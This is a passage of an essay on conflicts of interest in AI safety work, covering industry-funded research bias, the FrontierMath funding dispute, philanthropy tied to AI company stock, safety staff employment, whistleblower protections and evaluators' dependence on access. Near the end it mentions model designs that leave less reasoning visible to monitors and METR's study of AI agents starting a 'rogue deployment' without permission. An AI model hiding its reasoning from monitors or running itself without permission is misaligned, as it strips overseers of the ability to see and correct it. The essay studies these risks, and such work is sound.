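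Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

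The reviewers found no sign that the sponsored studies were sloppier. The sponsored studies were actually better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checks only the usual signs of a well-run study would therefore miss the bias.

Companies might simply test better drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs against the same competitors with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across her sample of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

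Most of the gap arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, trial length or type of patient did not explain it. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

Mixed funding may slightly reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. But the two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, which could explain some of the difference.

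Company money does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol, and its title states the main finding. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know whether its drug works. The company-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of the 28 others), though the difference could just about be due to chance. An AI company may likewise want honest research for its own decisions but prefer a favourable summary for the public.

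The 27% and 49% figures can't be applied to AI safety, because the field has few standard outcomes and hardly any cases of two sponsors testing the same thing. The finding about publication is more useful. If a company pays for ten safety studies and seven are published, readers need to know about the other three, but AI has no equivalent of the trial registers where they could find out.

### Evidence from computing

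Abdalla and Abdalla examined the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could establish the funding history of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received one. Including past jobs and student funding raised that number to 32.

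The study found that company money was common, but it did not measure the money's effects or compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Its figures also give little reason to think that companies were targeting their critics, since the share of all AI professors with known funding who had taken company money was also 58% (48 of 83). The four universities are unusually rich and well connected, and ethics papers from 2015 to 2020 were mostly about matters such as fairness, not catastrophe.

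Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, because there is no record comparable to the tobacco companies' internal memos, which court cases exposed. They think the money distorts research anyway. They also point out that Google accepted this reasoning when it suited the company, dismissing a critical campaign group's work because a rival, Oracle, had funded it.

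Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and his co-authors found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, but researchers usually write more than one paper, so the gap suggests that many recipients did not disclose the funding. The rest of their article is a collection of cases, mostly about social media, which can show that a form of influence exists but not how common it is.

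*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) covers a much larger sample, about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded less than 2% of the papers from 2015, 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with no declared funding.

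| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or charitable | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. The published percentages match this index divided by the number of papers, as the last column shows. That calculation favours small groups. Merging two identical sets of papers would double the number of papers but usually less than double h, so the percentage would fall even though no paper had lost citations. The median does not have this problem, and the median company-funded paper still received about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

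The study's title also claims "greater insularity" for company-funded work, because such papers cite one another somewhat more than other papers cite them. But the study's results show that papers in the other two groups were even more likely to favour their own group.

Citations measure attention, and companies attract it partly by releasing widely used tools. The study does not separate safety papers from the rest, and it ends in 2022. If the pattern holds for safety papers, company money would affect the field mostly by influencing which work newcomers read and build on.

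### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on it, when the previous best was 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

The headline refers to the fact, known to few people at the time of the announcement, that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later confirmed this. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests.

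More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the project and signed agreements to keep them secret. Most believed that only Epoch would use the problems. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Some had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

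People also wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said there was "a verbal agreement" not to, according to Fortune (2025), which had not heard back from OpenAI by publication. OpenAI's side later denied that the problems had guided the model's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen (The Decoder). The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

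None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but the contract still did damage. It gave contributors no chance to refuse and left readers with a promise they could not check. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it could study what the test demanded while its rivals could not, which made comparisons between companies unfair. A hard test of ability can also help a company make its models more able, so the mathematicians may have unknowingly added to C in the earlier arithmetic.

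Epoch apologised and promised to be more open in future. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists its donors with dates and amounts. It includes a $70,000 grant from March 2025, two months after the dispute, to improve FrontierMath. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation then called Open Philanthropy.

### Philanthropy and company stock

The same list shows how much an organisation can rely on one philanthropic source. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, nearly half of it from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another important funder of AI safety, gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026.

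Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary that traces these connections, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant.

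The share of all safety funding that these people provide is harder to estimate. The commentary credits Coefficient Giving with about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the total it could trace, but later describes the same $336 million as the organisation's spending on all causes since 2011. Both descriptions cannot be right, so the percentage is at best a rough guide. It also doesn't show how much of the money came from Anthropic shares, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook.

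That may change, because in January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the pledge at up to $37.8 billion, based on reported shareholdings and the company's valuation. The founders have not named recipients, but even a small fraction of that sum would exceed what safety research has received so far.

A gift of this kind ties the recipient's budget to the company's share price. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of Anthropic stock and plans to give away 80% of it. If a safety group the donor funds campaigns successfully for a rule that reduces the company's value by 10%, the donor will have $80 million less to give. Both have a conflict of interest, even if the donor supports the rule and the group never calculates the loss.

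This conflict of interest need not determine a rater's conclusions. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, receives most of its money from Tallinn and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. This suggests it is willing to criticise Anthropic, though we cannot know what scores a rater with other funding would have given.

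A stock market listing, for which Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026, weakens some of these ties and strengthens others. Shares in a private company are difficult to sell, so a donor with valuable shares may have little cash to give. After a listing, employees and investors can sell their shares and put the money elsewhere, though insiders usually have to wait first. Donors who have sold no longer lose money when a critical report lowers the share price, while those who keep their shares can see the price react within minutes.

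A stock market listing can also create hundreds of new donors among a company's staff. This would make the field less dependent on a single philanthropist, but many of the new donors would have worked for the same company, and a fall in its share price would reduce all their gifts at once.

### The case for taking the money

Some safety work is too expensive for most charities. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial and an estimate that industry funds 70% of trials. Without company money, the evidence would be less biased, but doctors would have far less of it.

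Companies can also provide support quickly. A company can give a researcher credit for its models within days, which matters when new models appear every few weeks. By contrast, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, complained that Coefficient Giving's decisions took about six months, during which he had no contact with it and had to live on his savings.

Another argument for company funding is fairness. AI companies create the risks that safety researchers study, and we expect a factory that pollutes a river to pay for cleaning it. If the companies do not pay, charities and taxpayers have to. But the factory does not choose the inspector who tests the water. The principle therefore supports a compulsory levy, with independent scientists awarding the grants, much more than it supports grants that a company can award and end as it likes. An advocate who accepts a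 voluntary grant can still argue that it is the only form of payment on offer.

Readers may trust research less if AI companies or their shareholders funded it, even when the research is sound. Oostrom notes some evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts, raised in interviews with 17 researchers, about the rigour and neutrality of research that AI companies produce. A group that wants to persuade legislators may therefore lose more credibility by taking a company grant than a group that builds technical tools, because users can check whether the tools work. METR and Apollo Research, whose value depends on people believing their findings, have adopted their own rules about funding.

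Refusing company money can also leave a group dependent on one philanthropist. Redwood Research, which tests methods of controlling AI, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may reflect only the timing of a large grant, and Redwood had savings to live on, but a group without savings would have closed. A group funded by both a company and a philanthropist is more likely to survive losing either one. This protection is weaker if the philanthropist's fortune is in the same company's shares.

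## Taking a job or a board seat inside an AI company

An employee usually depends on an AI company more than a grantee does. A university group that loses a grant keeps its offices and can still publish, whereas a dismissed employee loses a salary, colleagues and access to the company's models all at once. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI take these jobs anyway, because they think they can do more good inside.

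### How influence from inside is supposed to work

Employees can see models before release, read the results of internal tests and hear which safeguards a team skipped to meet a deadline, all of which outsiders cannot do. They can also change the models directly. A charity may publish a good method for catching misbehaving AI agents, but somebody at the company has to install it. Employees also help decide how long a test should run and whether a model is ready for release. A board member can vote to replace the chief executive. If these efforts fail, an employee can resign publicly, and reporters and legislators tend to listen to someone who has seen the problem and given up a large salary over it.

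These advantages come with drawbacks. Even safety staff usually add something to a company's capability, so the earlier comparison of months gained and lost applies to careers as well as projects. A respected researcher's name makes the company look careful. Staff are often paid partly in shares, which gives them a financial stake in the company's growth. Confidentiality rules cover much of an insider's valuable knowledge, so the people who know most about a danger may be the least free to describe it. An employee's views can also drift towards the company's over several years. Some of that change may be learning, since insiders see evidence that outsiders lack, but people find it hard to tell whether they are learning or conforming.

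### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith weighs most of these drawbacks as he explains his own choice. A philosopher by training, he spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should think and behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident, and he wanted to see first-hand what he had been writing about.

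One objection to the job itself is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he answers that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He adds that many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and that the document affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

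Critics also say that Anthropic, like its rivals, makes the world more dangerous by speeding up the race. Carlsmith thinks, with some doubt, that the company does more good than harm, because a leading developer can set an example in testing for dangers, share credible evidence of them and support regulation. He also doesn't think the answer settles what he should do, since he knows people doing safety work he considers worthwhile at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful. His position is consistent, because one person's effect can differ from their employer's, but someone who accepts it could stay at a company however harmful it became, as long as their own project was useful.

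Other advocates want to focus on slowing or halting AI development, and think this is easier from outside because the companies will resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he does not want to rely on it alone, since many versions of a pause are meant to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe.

His answer is weakest on the concentration of talent. He calls it a real concern that Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" by adding to their number. METR's founder, defending her own group against a similar charge, listed from memory 30 people with technical safety experience who had gone to Anthropic, and thought there were probably another 30 she was less sure about. When so many careful people share an employer, its culture can shape what much of the field believes, and fewer people are free to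 criticise the company.

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the company's communications staff informed of what he plans to write about AI, and he showed them the essay before he posted it. If he finds he cannot write as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

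To guard against a drift in his views, Carlsmith relies on staying in touch with people who disagree and on having published his main opinions before he joined, which lets readers compare them with what he writes later. He has also put his differences with the company on record. He is substantially more worried than the typical colleague about AI escaping human control, and thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation. But he alone decides when to leave, and the job may have changed the judgement he uses to decide.

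### Whether safety staff should hold shares

In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. An employee who persuades the company to drop out of the race could lose a lot of money, and so could the managers who make the decision. But he did not want to turn the money down casually. He could give much of it away, and it would also give him security, time, and the means to fund his own projects and help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

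Another Anthropic employee argued that their shares in the company had almost no effect on their judgement. The employee had pledged half of the shares to charity and could not recall thinking about their value when recommending something that would cost the company money. Colleagues planned to give far larger sums to similar causes, so the employee already had an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. Friends, status and the choice to live in San Francisco or Berkeley seemed to the employee to be much stronger influences. A critic replied that people often fail to notice what sways them. The colleagues' planned donations also show that one person cannot escape the conflict of interest just by giving their own shares away.

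The participants also disagreed about credibility. The public may take a warning more seriously from someone with no stake in the company, but an employee who holds shares can tell colleagues, "The safe choice will cost all of us money."

A company could avoid the problem of shares by paying safety staff the same total in cash. Asking them to refuse shares without replacing the money would cut their pay sharply and, as Carlsmith pointed out, might push some good researchers towards capability work. Cash is only a partial solution, because employees can also fear losing a salary, and the executives who make the final decision would keep their shares.

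### Whether someone less careful would take the job

People who work at AI companies often argue that someone less careful would otherwise have the job. Applicants do have to consider what would happen without them, but they also have to consider what else they could do. Suppose an advocate hired to test models would catch eight in ten serious faults, and the next candidate would catch seven. The advocate's contribution is the one extra fault caught in every ten. If the advocate could have done more good than that by advising legislators, taking the job was a mistake, even if they do it very well.

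How much difference an advocate makes by taking a job depends on who else would apply. A safety team at Anthropic chooses among many applicants who worry about AI, so the next candidate is probably careful too. The argument that someone less careful would otherwise get the job is therefore rather weak for safety posts, where advocates are most likely to use it. It is stronger for board seats and for jobs that attract ordinary ambitious people, such as head of product, because the alternative may be someone who gives little thought to catastrophe.

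This reasoning can also mislead when many people act on it. One researcher who declines a job changes very little, but if most careful applicants declined, the company might offer better terms, such as a firm right to publish, or it might hire people who do not care about safety. Nobody knows which would happen, and applicants who consider only their own decision have no reason to ask.

The argument also provides no criterion for leaving, because whatever a company does, its employees can say that their successors would be worse. An advocate who relies on it should write down a condition for leaving before starting, and ask someone outside the company to check periodically whether it has been met.

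### The OpenAI board from 2017 to 2023

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years and gained a seat on its board, which went to Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money would fund. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky and Dario lived in the same house.

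Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Outsiders can hardly judge what the seat achieved, because board discussions are private. During his time there, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Without him, it might have moved faster or given investors more control. Critics can reply that Open Philanthropy gave money and respectability to a company whose success set off the race that many of its own staff feared.

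On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had the power to dismiss him and belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the whole company. The four included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever reportedly played a key part in the attempt and later supported Altman's return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

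Altman had his job back within five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, which his removal had put in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself also mattered. Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, left the board, and Altman regained his own seat in March 2024. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that he was removed because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

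The directors had legal authority over a company whose value lay mostly in its staff, and the staff could leave for Microsoft. Directors in that position need support among employees and an explanation they can give in public before they act. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate them.

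### Promises to safety staff and warnings from them

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. That December the team published a method that might let people supervise such systems. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received its promised share. OpenAI had published no schedule for delivering it, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall in time to complain. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work.

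Warnings from employees have also had little effect until something went wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, staff have told OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its secrets fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

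Months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two other employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors, in a replay of the attack, raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. If so, the company could have fixed the fault that the two employees reported. They told people who had the power to fix it, but could not delay the tests themselves.

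Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors predicts the weakest precautions in a close race, so the new policy gives up the pause when it would matter most. Anthropic can argue in its defense that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to a less careful one. One participant in an online debate about the field's talent claims that many people joined the companies to work on conditional commitments like this one, that the commitments did not work out, and that these people are now very unlikely to leave.

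### The price of speaking after leaving

Resigning in protest only works if former employees can say why they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

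Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. But a company does not have to carry out such a threat for it to work, and nobody can count the people who kept quiet because of it.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because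 those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about came from legal conduct.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees can also put pressure on companies by acting together. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff from the top AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow development of the most advanced systems so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined "pacing" in this sense, counted 1,386 signatories, including herself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes her guess that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading companies.

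The companies' leaders took up the idea in September, after METR reported on the attack and a researcher's resignation drew wide attention. Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic with a warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports. METR's findings had shocked him, and after he resigned, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The letter may have helped persuade them, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the resignation and the attack. Supporting a slowdown by everyone also commits a chief executive to less than slowing down his own company would.

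Later that month David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Each of these warnings reduced the critic's later influence, since a person can resign only once and then stops learning what happens inside the company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

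Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of the background. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice if a model is planning something harmful. Over the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one, which he later shared with Greenblatt. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed company secrets first.

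Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation, and the two exchanged messages on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, but the company began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

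| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

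OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. The company generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

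The three researchers believe OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they say they never received written reasons, and Balesni thinks the company punished them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a letter they made public on 8 October, they urged OpenAI to bring in the outside assessors it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning visible, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

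The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has good reason to investigate a leak about its most valuable designs, and people who use disappearing messages lose evidence that might have cleared them. If OpenAI were dismissing people just for signing the July letter or criticising the company online, it would probably have dismissed far more than three. But these three had also worked closely with outsiders and argued against designs that might make the company's models more powerful, which gave OpenAI a stronger motive to remove them.

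OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member. Silicon reports that the company accused both of leaking information. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds his claim credible, but allows that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little about the latest dismissals.

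The dismissals affect colleagues in the same way whichever account is true. Korbak says that people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. If staff do not know what the three did wrong, they are safest avoiding any contact that might look similar. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, and he treats the quality of its rules on outside contact as an early test. The three researchers see the terms of OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors as a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Constantin, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom.

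### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. California has long forbidden employers to punish someone for reporting a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. This protection doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, the gap the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about.

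California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects certain employees at developers of the most powerful models who report activities they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must let staff report such dangers anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who does. In court, a dismissed employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

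SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger has to rely on the older law. SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not extend the same protection to disclosures to a newspaper, a campaign group or an outside evaluator such as METR.

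For the three OpenAI researchers, much would therefore depend on which reason a court accepted. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni over unapproved contact with outsiders, SB 53 would probably not help them. It might help if they could show that their warnings inside the company contributed to the dismissals, but they would also have to persuade the court that a general worry about unreadable models amounted to a specific and substantial danger.

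The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. But it applies only to breaches of particular EU laws, so it gives little help to someone warning of a danger that no EU rule covers.

Contracts can limit an employee's freedom to speak, but they can't remove it entirely. US securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements on that ground. Federal law also protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

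A candidate can ask for more than the freedom to publish that Carlsmith obtained, and has the most bargaining power before accepting the job. The contract could name outside groups the employee may discuss safety with, specify the channels for doing so, and require written reasons for any dismissal. It could also guarantee that the employee will not lose shares for criticizing the company. Few junior applicants could get all of this from a company with hundreds of other candidates. Even a strong contract only gives a dismissed employee grounds to sue, and the company may have released several more models by the time a court rules.

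## Evaluating a company's models with its permission

Evaluators keep some of the freedom that employees give up. If OpenAI dislikes what a METR researcher writes, it cannot stop the researcher's salary or take back shares. But it can refuse to show METR its next model, and an organisation that exists to assess unreleased models needs regular access to them.

### What evaluators and companies exchange

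To judge the danger, an evaluator needs the strongest model a company uses internally, the model's unedited reasoning as it works, and an honest account of what staff use it for and how they monitor it.

Companies invite outside evaluators for their own reasons. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. A private report can reveal a blind spot, but building trust requires the evaluator to tell the public something, and most of the disputes are about what to disclose. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study that material and report their conclusions.

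A company that lets outsiders test its models can gain credibility in the form of better safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. A company can apparently earn some of that credit by giving testers access, whatever they find.

Evaluators need more from a company to reach a more valuable verdict. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, heads AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

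Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them in advance could train on them, as people suspected in the FrontierMath case. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a form of testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. It makes a test score more trustworthy but does not help an evaluator find out how the company uses its models.

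### How access creates dependence without payment

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It relies on both for its research and engineering as well as its assessments. A dispute with a company over one report could therefore disrupt much of its other work.

Evaluators can soften a report without any selfish motive. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out ten more assessments at a company, and publishing a harsh but accurate paragraph would raise the chance of losing them all from 5% to 15%. On average, publishing it would lose one assessment. The evaluator might decide that the public would learn more from that assessment than from the paragraph, and cut the paragraph. An evaluator who made the same calculation for every report would never publish such a paragraph.

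Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads the public benefit corporation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The Reuters report appears in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post from its earlier years, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. It said it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access but did not yet have them, so there was little it could insist on.

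### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission.

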